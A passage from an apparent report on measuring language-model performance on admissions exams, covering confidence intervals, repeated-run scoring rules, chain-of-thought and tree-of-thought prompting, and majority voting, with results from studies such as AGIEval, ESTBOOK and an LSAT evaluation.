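| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

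The correction is small for RACE-H, the most exam-like of the three benchmarks, which has only three or four questions per passage. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, and the correction triples its standard error.

Because Ku asked each LSAT question separately, a chance misreading in one response couldn't affect the next question, so the simple $W/K$ still holds. A student reads the passage once and carries any misunderstanding through the whole set. If researchers asked a model all the questions in one conversation, its random errors would also cluster, and its scores would vary more from run to run.

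### Short exams and scores near 100%

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that this interval works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but is usually much too narrow for those with fewer than a few hundred.

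Kimi K2 Thinking's perfect LSAT score is the clearest example. With 77 right answers out of 77, the estimated standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1\times 0}{77}}=0$$

and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, this would mean that Kimi can never get an LSAT question wrong, although it made 29 mistakes on the older ones. For Claude's 76 right answers, the interval runs from 96.2% to 101.2%, which includes impossible scores.

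The standard error is calculated from the same answers as the score, so a lucky run raises the score and also shrinks the margin around it. A model with a true accuracy of 98% has a 21% chance of answering all 77 questions correctly. When it does, the interval shrinks to the single value 100% and misses the true accuracy. For this model, a 95% interval contains the true accuracy only about 79% of the time.

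The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For each possible true accuracy, it asks whether the observed score would be surprising, and keeps the accuracies for which it wouldn't. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed accuracy as a fraction and $z$ is 1.96, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Right answers out of 77 | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
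|---|---|---|
| 77 (Kimi K2 Thinking) | 100% to 100% | 95.2% to 100% |
| 76 (Claude Opus 4, main test) | 96.2% to 101.2% | 93.0% to 99.8% |
| 72 (Claude Opus 4, first of five) | 88.0% to 99.0% | 85.7% to 97.2% |

Kimi's accuracy of 97.2% on the older questions is well within its Wilson interval. The intervals for Claude's two scores overlap, but this does little to show whether chance caused the gap, because the intervals account for variation in which questions are chosen and both scores come from the same 77 questions.

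A better interval shows the uncertainty more clearly but doesn't reduce it. Miller calculates how large a real difference between two models must be for a test to detect it 80% of the time. With 198 questions and plausible values for the variances, the difference must be 13.2 points with one run of each model and 7.5 points with ten runs of each. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 969 questions even if the models' answers had no random variation.

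### Right on average, in most runs or in every run

So far, the score has been the average accuracy over all runs. A researcher who asks each question several times can also count a question as correct only if the model gets it right in most runs, or in every run. These rules can give very different results from the same answers. Take five questions that a model answers five times each:

| Chance of a right answer | Average accuracy | Right in at least 3 of 5 runs | Right in all 5 runs |
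|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 59% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 8% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 1% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected score on the test | 58% | 60% | 34% |

As with a panel's majority answer, the "most runs" rule can raise or lower the total. Both directions occur in Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, who gave models questions from Tel Aviv University exams five times each:

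| Model and question type | Average accuracy | Right in at least 3 of 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, multiple choice | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| Claude 3.5, multiple choice | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 3.5, short answers | 49.3% | 46.7% |

Requiring a right answer in every run makes a much bigger difference. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions 100 times each. They then applied three standards and compared each result with 25%, the expected accuracy of a blind guess among four options:

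| Standard for a correct question | GPT-4o, points above 25% | GPT-4o mini, points above 25% |
|---|---|---|
| right at least 51 times in 100 | 21.7 | 14.1 |
| right at least 90 times in 100 | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| right all 100 times | 5.1 | 4.5 |

In a direct comparison, GPT-4o scored 17.7 points lower under the strictest standard than under the loosest, and GPT-4o mini scored 10.6 points lower. The temperature was 0 throughout, so these drops are also examples of how much a model's answers can vary at that setting.

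Both models did far better at every standard than someone who guessed afresh each time. Such a guesser would have practically no chance of getting even one question right 100 times in a row, or even 51 times out of 100. Meincke and colleagues write that at the strictest standard neither model did significantly better than random guessing, but 25% is the wrong benchmark here, because only a guesser who picked one option per question and stuck to it would score that.

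Whether a change of prompt seems to matter can also depend on the scoring rule. When Meincke and colleagues removed an instruction about the format of the answer, GPT-4o's score fell by 8.6 points and GPT-4o mini's by 12.1 points at the strictest standard. At the loosest standard, neither score changed significantly.

A score that counts a question only if the model gets it right every time also depends on the number of runs. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly has a 59% chance of doing so five times in a row, but almost no chance of doing so 100 times in a row. Reports that use this rule need to state how many runs they required.

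The newer models in Ku's study are more consistent, but the rule would still lower their scores. Claude Opus 4's first answers were right on 97.1% of the older LSAT questions, but it gave the same answer all five times on only 91.7%, so it can't have been right all five times on more than 91.7%. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's first answers were right on 58.7%, and it gave the same answer all five times on 35.3%.

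The strict rule suits someone who wants to rely on a model without checking its answers. It doesn't suit a comparison with exam candidates or ESTBOOK's students, whose scores come from answering each question once. A student who guesses correctly between two remaining options gets full credit without having to answer the question four more times. Average accuracy also gives the model credit for lucky guesses, because it estimates the score the model would get on a single attempt.

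## Solved examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt

GPT-4 correctly answered 64.6% of the SAT Math questions in *AGIEval* when prompted for only the answer, and 95.0% when prompted to reason step by step. Changing the temperature or averaging over more runs rarely changes a score that much.

### One question under four prompts

One of these SAT questions gives two equations and asks for the solution $(x, y)$:

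$$3x+4y=-23,\qquad 2y-x=-19$$

The options are (A) (−5, −2), (B) (3, −8), (C) (4, −6) and (D) (9, −6).

An answer-only prompt asks for the letter and nothing else. Few-shot prompts add solved questions and chain-of-thought prompts ask for working, and researchers can combine the two by adding an explanation to each solved question. They call a prompt without any examples zero-shot. AGIEval's researchers used all four combinations:

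| Prompt | What surrounds the question | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, zero-shot | "Among A to D, the answer is:" after it | a letter |
| Answer-only, few-shot | solved questions before it, each with its answer | a letter |
| Chain-of-thought, zero-shot | "Let's think step by step" after it | its working, then a letter |
| Chain-of-thought, few-shot | solved questions before it, each with an explanation and its answer | an explanation, then a letter |

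In the third case, the researchers called the model twice. They first collected its reasoning, then added it to the prompt and asked for the letter of its answer.

GPT-4 solves the two equations as a good student might. It rewrites the second equation as $x=2y+19$, substitutes this into the first to get $10y+57=-23$, and finds $y=-8$ and $x=3$, which is option B. Option A also satisfies the first equation, so someone who checked only that equation could choose A by mistake.

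Both kinds of chain-of-thought prompt date from 2022. Wei and colleagues added written reasoning steps to the solved examples, and Kojima and colleagues then got a similar effect without examples by adding "Let's think step by step". Ku notes in a short history of the method that results at that stage still depended on how researchers phrased the prompt.

### How written steps help and hurt

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. If its first token has to be the answer letter, it must solve both equations in one token's worth of computation. When it writes out its working, the software feeds each token back in as input, so once the model has written $y=-8$, it only needs to substitute that into $x=2y+19$. Ku also cites a theoretical result that written steps let models with a fixed number of layers solve problems they otherwise couldn't.

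If $q$ is the question, $r$ a piece of working the model might write, and $a$ the right answer, then the chance of getting the question right is

$$p(a\mid q)=\sum_r p(r\mid q)\,p(a\mid q,r)$$

This is an average over everything the model might write. Correct steps raise the chance of a right answer and wrong steps lower it, because the model uses both as input for what it writes next. If GPT-4 had written 47 instead of 57 for $3\times 19$, it would have arrived at (5, −7). That isn't among the options, so the model might notice the slip on a multiple-choice exam, but it wouldn't have that clue on a question with a typed answer.

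Tang and colleagues describe an error of this kind on a GRE question, where the task is to find the smallest of three consecutive odd integers that add up to 111. Claude wrote $x+(x+1)+(x+2)=111$, and solving that equation correctly still gives a wrong answer, 36, which is even. The correct equation, $x+(x+2)+(x+4)=111$, gives 35.

Suppose each step is right with a probability of 95% and the model never goes back to fix a mistake. If all the steps are right, it picks the right option 98% of the time, and otherwise 10% of the time:

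| Steps | Chance that all are right | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% |
| 10 | 60% | 63% |
| 20 | 36% | 42% |

If the same model is right 65% of the time when it answers directly, writing out its reasoning helps on a five-step question but slightly hurts on a ten-step one. These numbers are hypothetical, and a model that checks its work would do better.

Writing out the steps sometimes doesn't change the answer. When Tang and colleagues asked for the value of $3x+2$ at $x=5$, the models answered 17 whether or not they wrote out the multiplication. AGIEval's annotators also found that models occasionally gave a wrong conclusion first and then produced reasoning that contradicted it.

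### Which exam sections benefit

AGIEval's four prompts make it possible to separate the effect of examples from the effect of steps. These are GPT-4's scores:

| Exam section | Zero-shot, answer only | Zero-shot, steps | Few-shot, answer only | Few-shot, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 64.6 | 95.0 | 71.8 | 89.6 |
| GRE and GMAT algebra problems | 40.6 | 73.2 | 50.8 | 74.0 |
| Gaokao physics | 39.0 | 45.5 | 43.5 | 54.5 |
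| LSAT logical reasoning | 80.6 | 80.6 | 85.9 | 84.5 |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 85.9 | 85.1 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 35.2 | 34.4 | 33.9 | 31.7 |
| SAT English | 88.8 | 85.9 | 88.8 | 85.9 |
| Gaokao Chinese | 53.3 | 44.7 | 61.4 | 51.6 |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 56.4 | 58.4 | 59.2 | 61.3 |

The average gain is two points, but scores rose by more than 30 points in algebra and fell by nearly nine in Chinese. The small changes mean little. On the analytical section, the zero-shot drop from 35.2% to 34.4% is two questions out of 230, and on SAT English the drop is six out of 206. The gains in algebra are much too large to be due to chance, and the two older models in the study also improved on SAT Math, by 19 and 28 points.

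For SAT Math, the prompt decides how GPT-4 compares with people. AGIEval's human average of 66% is 29 points below GPT-4's score with steps and slightly above its score without them. (As that average probably corresponds to an accuracy of about 60%, GPT-4 may have been a little ahead even without steps.)

AGIEval concludes that the benefit of step-by-step reasoning depends on the task, the model and the language. The evidence on language is mixed. The paper reports that this reasoning helps with mathematics in English but hurts on the Chinese gaokao, yet GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice gaokao mathematics rose with it from 47.0% to 50.7%.

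Step-by-step reasoning doesn't help with the LSAT's analytical section, even though its logic puzzles take many steps to solve. *Lost in the Logic* (Malik, 2024) studied this section in more depth, using 413 questions. Given worked explanations as examples, GPT-4, the best of the models tested, got only 33% right.

One puzzle assigns each of six cookbooks to fall or spring under four rules. The worked explanation derives two possible scenarios from the rules, then checks each option against them. Other puzzles are better solved by checking the options directly. Malik suggests that this variety limits what a model can learn from solved examples, since each one shows only one method.

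The examples can't be the whole problem, though, because GPT-4 did no better when AGIEval tested it without them. The steps themselves were often wrong, and writing more steps like these doesn't lead to the right answer. In one case from AGIEval, a rule excludes Ortega and Paine from a team if Myers is on it. A model rejected a team for including Ortega and Paine, although Myers wasn't on it.

### Three prompts in Brazil

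Godoy got a very different result on Alvorada-Bench. All twenty models answered its 4,515 questions with a plain zero-shot prompt, a prompt that assigned them a role, and a chain-of-thought prompt. Changing the prompt usually changed a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The largest difference was 1.6 points, for Claude 3 Opus, while o3's accuracy varied by only 0.1 points.

About a sixth of the questions are on mathematics, so a gain of 9.5 points on those questions alone would raise a model's total by only 1.6 points. A gain like GPT-4's on SAT Math would still have been noticeable.

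The format of the replies may explain why it didn't. Godoy required a structured reply with four fields: the chosen option, the model's confidence, how difficult the question seemed, and the type of thinking it called for. None of the fields was for writing out the reasoning. A model that filled them in right away wrote no steps, even if the prompt told it to reason step by step. In that case, the three prompts would have differed little in how much reasoning they led the model to write.

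A reasoning model such as o3 is not affected by this, because it reasons before it starts the reply. Godoy concludes that the wording of the prompt matters little for such models, which fits the results. The experiment probably doesn't show how written steps would have affected the other models.

### Few-shot and chain-of-thought scores in ESTBOOK

ESTBOOK's table compares few-shot with chain-of-thought prompting on 29 question types. The few-shot scores listed for GPT-5 are probably GPT-4o's, so GPT-4V gives a cleaner comparison. Qwen-VL-Max could also be used, although its chain-of-thought scores seem to come from newer runs than its few-shot scores.

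| Question type | GPT-4V, few-shot | GPT-4V, chain-of-thought | Qwen, few-shot | Qwen, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL reading, inference and reference | 63.4 | 85.3 | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| SAT algebra | 28.4 | 44.0 | 35.8 | 50.1 |
| GMAT critical reasoning | 62.3 | 77.9 | 57.4 | 75.6 |
| SAT data analysis | 56.7 | 70.9 | 54.6 | 67.2 |
| TOEFL listening, factual information | 93.7 | 95.7 | 74.7 | 70.8 |
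| GRE quantitative comparison | 55.3 | 57.3 | 54.7 | 50.3 |
| SAT English conventions | 84.7 | 89.3 | 81.3 | 77.2 |
| SAT geometry and trigonometry | 66.7 | 64.7 | 33.3 | 30.4 |

GPT-4V scored higher with chain-of-thought on 28 of the 29 question types, with a median gain of 4.0 points. On geometry, it scored 2.0 points lower, a difference of about three questions out of 153. Qwen scored lower with chain-of-thought on eight types. Its drop of 4.1 points on English conventions is several times larger than its variation between runs, but a change in the set-up between the older and newer runs could have caused it.

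GPT-4V beat the average of ESTBOOK's five students on three of the 29 question types with few-shot prompting and on 14 with chain-of-thought prompting. Some of the new leads, such as 0.3 points on English conventions, are well within the students' margin of error.

Tang and colleagues attribute some of the failures to early mistakes. On GRE sentence equivalence, where the test taker must find two words that give a sentence the same meaning, a model may choose a plausible but wrong word, and its later steps then support that choice. They also say that chain-of-thought sometimes leads to unnecessary steps and arithmetic errors in SAT algebra. This may happen on individual questions, but algebra is among the question types with the largest gains.

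The two prompts overlap because ESTBOOK's few-shot examples also contain steps. The sample in the paper's appendix solves $(x-2)(x+3)=0$ by noting that one of the factors must be zero, then lists the solutions 2 and −3. A model that imitates this will write out steps without being told to. The chain-of-thought prompt adds the instruction but apparently leaves out the five examples.

A gain in the table could therefore understate the benefit of written steps, because the few-shot score may already include some of that benefit. A loss could come from the missing examples rather than from the steps. GPT-4V's few-shot score of 28.4% on algebra isn't far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so it probably didn't write many useful steps on those questions.

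More specific instructions had a larger effect on some questions. For GMAT integrated reasoning, which combines tables with text, Tang and colleagues told the models to match each item in the text to a place in the table before calculating. GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 13.8% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting to 59.7%, just above the students' 59.2%. The researchers designed this prompt after studying where models went wrong on ESTBOOK, so the gain might be smaller on new questions. The five students also received no comparable advice, so the comparison may favor GPT-4V.

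### Reasoning models and the LSAT

An instruction to think step by step should add little for a reasoning model, which does so anyway. Ku tested this with three prompts on the LSAT:

- The minimal prompt contained the question and asked "What is the answer?"
- The expert prompt told the model that it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect score. It had to identify premises and conclusions, rule out each wrong option with a reason, and confirm its choice.
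- The letter-only prompt told the model to respond with the letter and "Nothing else."

| Model | Minimal | Expert | Letter-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
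| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |

These are accuracies on the 1,037 older questions, where GPT-5's scores differ by only two or three questions. Ku also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data show that a difference is small, rather than just failing to show that there is one. For GPT-5 and Claude, all differences between prompts were within two percentage points, overall and in each section.

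On the 77 questions from April 2025, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt. This difference was statistically significant, but the advantage disappeared on the larger set, so it was most likely due to chance.

These models can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before replying with a single letter, so "letter-only" describes only the visible reply.

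To measure what the reasoning contributes, Ku turned it off in the two models whose interfaces allowed this:

| Model and section | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, logical reasoning | 99.1 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5, reading comprehension | 98.5 | 95.8 |
| Claude Opus 4, logical reasoning | 97.9 | 94.0 |
| Claude Opus 4, reading comprehension | 97.8 | 97.5 |

Overall, GPT-5 lost 3.4 points and Claude 2.5. GPT-5's mistakes nearly quadrupled, from 12 to 47, and Claude's more than doubled, from 22 to 48. Almost all of Claude's additional mistakes were in logical reasoning. GPT-5 got worse in both sections, though somewhat more in logical reasoning.

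A model may still write out steps when its thinking phase is turned off. The thinking-on scores come from the minimal prompt, which lets a model explain its answer in the visible reply. If Ku used the same prompt with thinking off, GPT-5 and Claude may have done part of their reasoning in the reply, in which case the drops of 3.4 and 2.5 points would understate how much reasoning helps.

### Models that reason when told not to

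In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how often models write out their reasoning when the prompt asks only for an answer. They tested 29 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with up to 35 billion parameters. None of their benchmarks is an admissions exam. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers logic and language. They averaged results over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates so that the findings would not depend on the wording of a single prompt.

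Each model answered every question in three ways:

1. With chain-of-thought, the prompt asked it to think step by step.
2. For the requested baseline, the prompt asked for only the final answer, without working.
3. For the forced baseline, the researchers wrote the beginning of the reply themselves, up to the opening bracket of the answer, and the software stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

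The forced baseline leaves practically no room for written reasoning, while the requested baseline relies on the model to follow the instruction, which models often didn't do. On average, 43% of the requested answers on each mathematics benchmark ran past 16 tokens, as did 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

Some long answers only repeated the question and contained no reasoning. Ariel and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the long answers contained a reasoning step, and checked its judgments against those of human raters. By this measure, 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500 contained one. A third of the answers were long even when the prompt included the instruction "Do not show any working under any circumstances".

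An instruction changes the probabilities of the next tokens but doesn't block any of them. Developers train models on many worked solutions, so the opening words of a solution can remain likely despite the instruction. Once the model has written those words, it is likely to continue with more working. Models also gave long answers more often on harder questions, where reasoning is most useful.

This shrinks the measured benefit of chain-of-thought. Let $C$ be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought, $F$ its accuracy when forced to answer directly, and $w$ the share of requested answers in which it reasons anyway. If those answers are as good as chain-of-thought answers and the rest are as good as forced ones, its requested accuracy is $wC+(1-w)F$, and the measured gain is

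$$C-\bigl[wC+(1-w)F\bigr]=(1-w)(C-F)$$

Suppose a model scores 60% with chain-of-thought and 40% when forced to answer without it, a true gain of 20 points. If the baseline prompt only asks the model to skip the reasoning, and the model still reasons on half the questions, its baseline score is 50% and the gain appears to be only 10 points.

The effect was large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. When asked for only the final answer on MATH-500, it gave long answers to 79% of the questions. Chain-of-thought raised its score by 2.7 points over the requested baseline but by 16.0 over the forced one. If long answers are counted as reasoned ones, the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points over the requested baseline, close to the measured 2.7. The formula worked less well elsewhere and failed on a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, where answers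 are often long only because they contain long names.

Models differ in how often they reason unasked, so the choice of baseline also affects which ones seem to benefit most. A model that truly gains 20 points from reasoning, but already reasons unasked on 80% of the questions, appears to gain only 4. That is less than the gain measured for a model that truly gains 10 and never reasons unasked. Switching the baseline reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs, while changing only the template did so in 4–8%.

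Solved examples can have a similar effect. Five examples that showed only answers cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%. Within the requested baseline, these examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, apparently because they stopped models from reasoning. Within the forced baseline, where models were already not reasoning, the examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

AGIEval notes that chat models such as GPT-4 can write reasoning steps unasked in the zero-shot setting. On competition mathematics, GPT-4's answer-only score fell from 35.7% to 15.1% when the prompt included examples with only answers, perhaps because the examples led it to skip those steps. But its score also fell from 47.7% to 25.3% when the prompts with and without examples both called for steps, so the examples must have hurt in some other way too. If GPT-4 wrote out some steps unasked on SAT Math, its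 30-point gain there underestimates the benefit of step-by-step reasoning.

The forced baseline isn't always the better choice. Starting a model's reply and cutting it short can change how it answers, and someone who plans to ask a model for short answers needs to know how well it does when asked for them. Exam candidates can write out their working, so a score from a model that can do the same is a closer comparison. The answer-only baseline matters when a researcher wants to attribute the model's lead to its reasoning.

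It is becoming harder to test whether a gain comes from reasoning. According to Ariel and colleagues, three leading developers' flagship models no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Among eight smaller models that can still run without reasoning, changing the baseline reversed which model gained more from reasoning in 11 of 28 pairs. Ku's figures of 3.4 points for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Claude therefore don't establish that GPT-5 benefits more from reasoning than Claude does.

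## Tree-of-thought, majority voting and multiple attempts

A chain-of-thought response follows one line of reasoning, so an early mistake often ruins the answer. Researchers can instead have the model try several lines of reasoning and choose among them, either after every step (tree-of-thought prompting) or once the answers are complete (majority voting). Both methods can raise an exam score, but they give the model several attempts at each question, which makes it harder to decide which human score to compare it with.

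### Searching a tree of partial solutions

Yao and colleagues introduced tree-of-thought in 2023. One of their test tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to get 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The method treats each arithmetic step as a "thought":

1. The model proposes several first steps. For example, 13 − 9 = 4 leaves the numbers 4, 4 and 10, while 10 + 13 = 23 leaves 4, 9 and 23.
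2. In separate requests, the model scores how likely each set of remaining numbers is to lead to 24. No combination of 4, 9 and 23 does, so a good judge gives that set a low score.
3. The software keeps the few partial solutions with the highest scores and drops the rest.
4. The model proposes next steps for each one that is left, and the scoring and selection start again. From 4, 4 and 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6.
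5. The search stops when a branch reaches an answer, here 4 × 6 = 24, or a maximum depth.

Another version follows a single branch to its end, then backtracks and tries an alternative. The judge can also be a different model. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes separately trained scorers, which rate partial solutions between 0 and 1.

GPT-4 solved 4% of the Game of 24 puzzles with chain-of-thought prompting and 74% with tree-of-thought. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that tree-of-thought also did better on creative writing and small crosswords, and that it uses a lot of computation.

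Suppose an exam question takes three steps, the model proposes three continuations of each partial solution, and the software keeps the best two. If one call produces all three proposals and each proposal needs its own scoring call, the count is:

| Step | Proposal calls | Scoring calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| All | 5 | 15 | 20 |

In general, with $k$ proposals per partial solution, $v$ scoring calls per proposal, $b$ partial solutions kept and $d$ steps, the number of calls is

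$$(1+kv)\,\bigl(1+(d-1)\,b\bigr)$$

Scoring every proposal three times, as is standard for the Game of 24, would raise the total from 20 model calls to 50. An ordinary chain-of-thought answer takes one call.

### One prompt or many calls

Another technique with almost the same name needs much less computation. Hulbert's *Using Tree-of-Thought Prompting to boost ChatGPT's reasoning* (May 2023) replaces the search with a single prompt. A copy of the prompt on Ecosyste.ms begins "Imagine three different experts are answering this question." The experts each write down one step, share it with the group and go on to the next.

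With this prompt, the model writes all three experts' reasoning in one response, so each expert's text influences the next. No software scores the branches or removes bad ones. In the full tree-of-thought method, a program outside the model controls the search and calls the model repeatedly with different prompts, as *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) explains.

Researchers use the name "tree-of-thought" for both single prompts and searches that make many model calls, so a "tree-of-thought" score can come from one call per question or from dozens. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025), for example, tested a prompt with three simulated experts and described it as a tree with depth 2 and breadth 3.

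It isn't clear which kind of tree-of-thought ESTBOOK used. Tang and colleagues cite Yao's paper, and under their template the model generates candidate thoughts, expands each of them, optionally scores or prunes them, and ends with the answer and the chosen path. A model could do all this in one response, and the template appears in a list with two ordinary prompts. But a note on computing resources includes tree-of-thought among the "multi-sample prompting strategies", which suggests several calls. The paper doesn't give the number of branches, the depth or the number of calls.

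The template's worked example doesn't help much, because it never solves its equation, $3x^2-10x+7=0$. It lists factorising, the quadratic formula and Vieta's formulas, which relate the solutions to the coefficients. It then uses Vieta's formulas, described as the most efficient method, but ends after showing that the solutions add up to 10/3 and multiply to 7/3. Factorising into $(3x-7)(x-1)$ would have given the solutions, 7/3 and 1, directly.

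### ESTBOOK's tree-of-thought scores

GPT-5 scored higher with tree-of-thought than with chain-of-thought on 21 of ESTBOOK's 29 question types and lower on 8. The median change was a gain of 1.6 points, but the gains were concentrated in the 9 quantitative types, where the median was 12.5 points, compared with about 1 point on the other 20.

The table shows the change in percentage points from chain-of-thought to tree-of-thought:

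| Question type | GPT-4V | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen-VL-Max | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT algebra | +16.9 | +22.9 | +26.8 | +21.6 | +31.5 | +29.7 |
| GRE data interpretation | +17.3 | +26.7 | +24.4 | +23.9 | +21.2 | +19.9 |
| GMAT problem solving | +6.9 | +23.1 | +2.7 | +12.5 | +8.1 | +10.1 |
| GRE quantitative comparison | −6.0 | −0.3 | −3.6 | −13.3 | −4.6 | −5.3 |
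| SAT English conventions | −8.0 | −7.5 | −4.1 | −1.5 | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| TOEFL reading, factual information | −12.1 | −22.7 | −1.9 | −3.1 | +4.6 | +2.2 |

With tree-of-thought, GPT-5 improved from 53.2% to 76.1% on algebra and from 36.5% to 63.2% on data interpretation. All six models improved a lot on both, so chance is not a plausible explanation. All six also did worse on quantitative comparison, so tree-of-thought doesn't help with all numerical questions.

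GPT-5's drop on TOEFL factual reading, from 93.2% to 70.5%, is harder to trust. Another table in the paper names the best model and prompt for each question type, and for this one it lists GPT-5 with tree-of-thought. That can't be right if the score was 70.5%. However, the same table says that people were better at GRE data interpretation, where five of the six models beat the students with tree-of-thought, so it may be the table that is wrong. GPT-4V also lost 12.1 points on factual reading, which makes a real drop more believable. (GPT-4V's loss on English conventions is doubtful too, because its tree-of-thought score differs between the paper's two versions.)

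GPT-5 beats the students' average on 18 question types with chain-of-thought and on 19 with tree-of-thought. With tree-of-thought, it moves ahead of the students on SAT algebra, GRE text completion and GRE data interpretation, but falls behind them on English conventions and TOEFL factual reading.

A gain of 23 points on algebra is surprising for a reasoning model, which can already try different approaches and backtrack in its chain of thought. The limit of 2,048 tokens per response in ESTBOOK's settings may explain it. If that limit applied and tree-of-thought used several calls, the model could have written up to 2,048 tokens in each call. The gain would then come partly from the extra tokens rather than from branching. Tang and colleagues could test this by giving chain-of-thought the same total number of tokens.

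### A text completion question that went wrong

Tang and colleagues use a GRE question to show how branching can hurt. The sentence opens with "Although". Its first half grants that the ___ of new technology may seem to be rising, and its second half describes the actual pace since the Industrial Revolution as fairly ___. The options are pairs:

- tempo, constant
- novelty, sporadic
- velocity, erratic

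"Although" signals a contrast with acceleration, so the second blank should be "constant". With chain-of-thought, the model processed the whole sentence and identified the contrast. With tree-of-thought, it explored the blanks separately, looked up what each word meant, and answered "velocity, erratic". "Velocity" fits the first blank well enough, but "erratic" doesn't provide the contrast.

Tang and colleagues say that the model got confused by the many branches and partial fits, and suggest that complex prompts can add "cognitive overhead". This is an interpretation of one response, and the paper doesn't report an experiment comparing branches for single blanks with branches for whole pairs on the same questions and model. Across all 620 text completion questions, tree-of-thought was more accurate than chain-of-thought for five of the six models. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 82.1%.

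Two of the paper's other explanations have the same problem. It says that irrelevant branches can take over in GMAT data sufficiency, yet five of six models improved on it. It also says that models may spread their reasoning over several parts of a chart in GRE data interpretation without putting it back together, but every model gained at least 17 points there. Such failures may well occur on individual questions. They don't explain the overall pattern, and the paper has no comparable explanation for quantitative comparison, one of two types on which all six models got worse. (The other is IELTS short answers, where the drops were at most 2.6 points.)

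### Voting on complete answers

Self-consistency is a simpler way to use several attempts. The model answers the same question several times with chain-of-thought, at a temperature high enough for the reasoning to vary, and the software takes the most common final answer. If $a_1,\dots,a_K$ are the sampled answers, the result is

$$\hat{a}=\arg\max_a \;\#\{k : a_k=a\}$$

where # counts how many of the samples gave answer $a$. When Wang and colleagues introduced the method, it raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, according to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026).

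Voting helps only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a five-option question correctly:

| How the other 60% is distributed | One answer | Vote of five | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% on each of the four wrong options | 40% | 55% | 100% |
| all on one wrong option | 40% | 32% | 0% |

(The 55% assumes that the software breaks ties at random.) Voting can therefore lower accuracy when a question has a tempting wrong option, which exam writers try hard to provide.

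Ku tested votes of five on the LSAT. These are the results for the 1,037 older questions:

| Model | First answer | Vote of five | First answers that were wrong | Corrected by the vote | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 28 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 30 | 13 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 98.6% | 25 | 14 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 97.8% | 30 | 9 | 2 |
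| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 98.4% | 29 | 14 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.5% | 94.9% | 57 | 11 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 58.7% | 62.6% | 428 | 98 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.9% | 68.9% | 374 | 99 | 48 |

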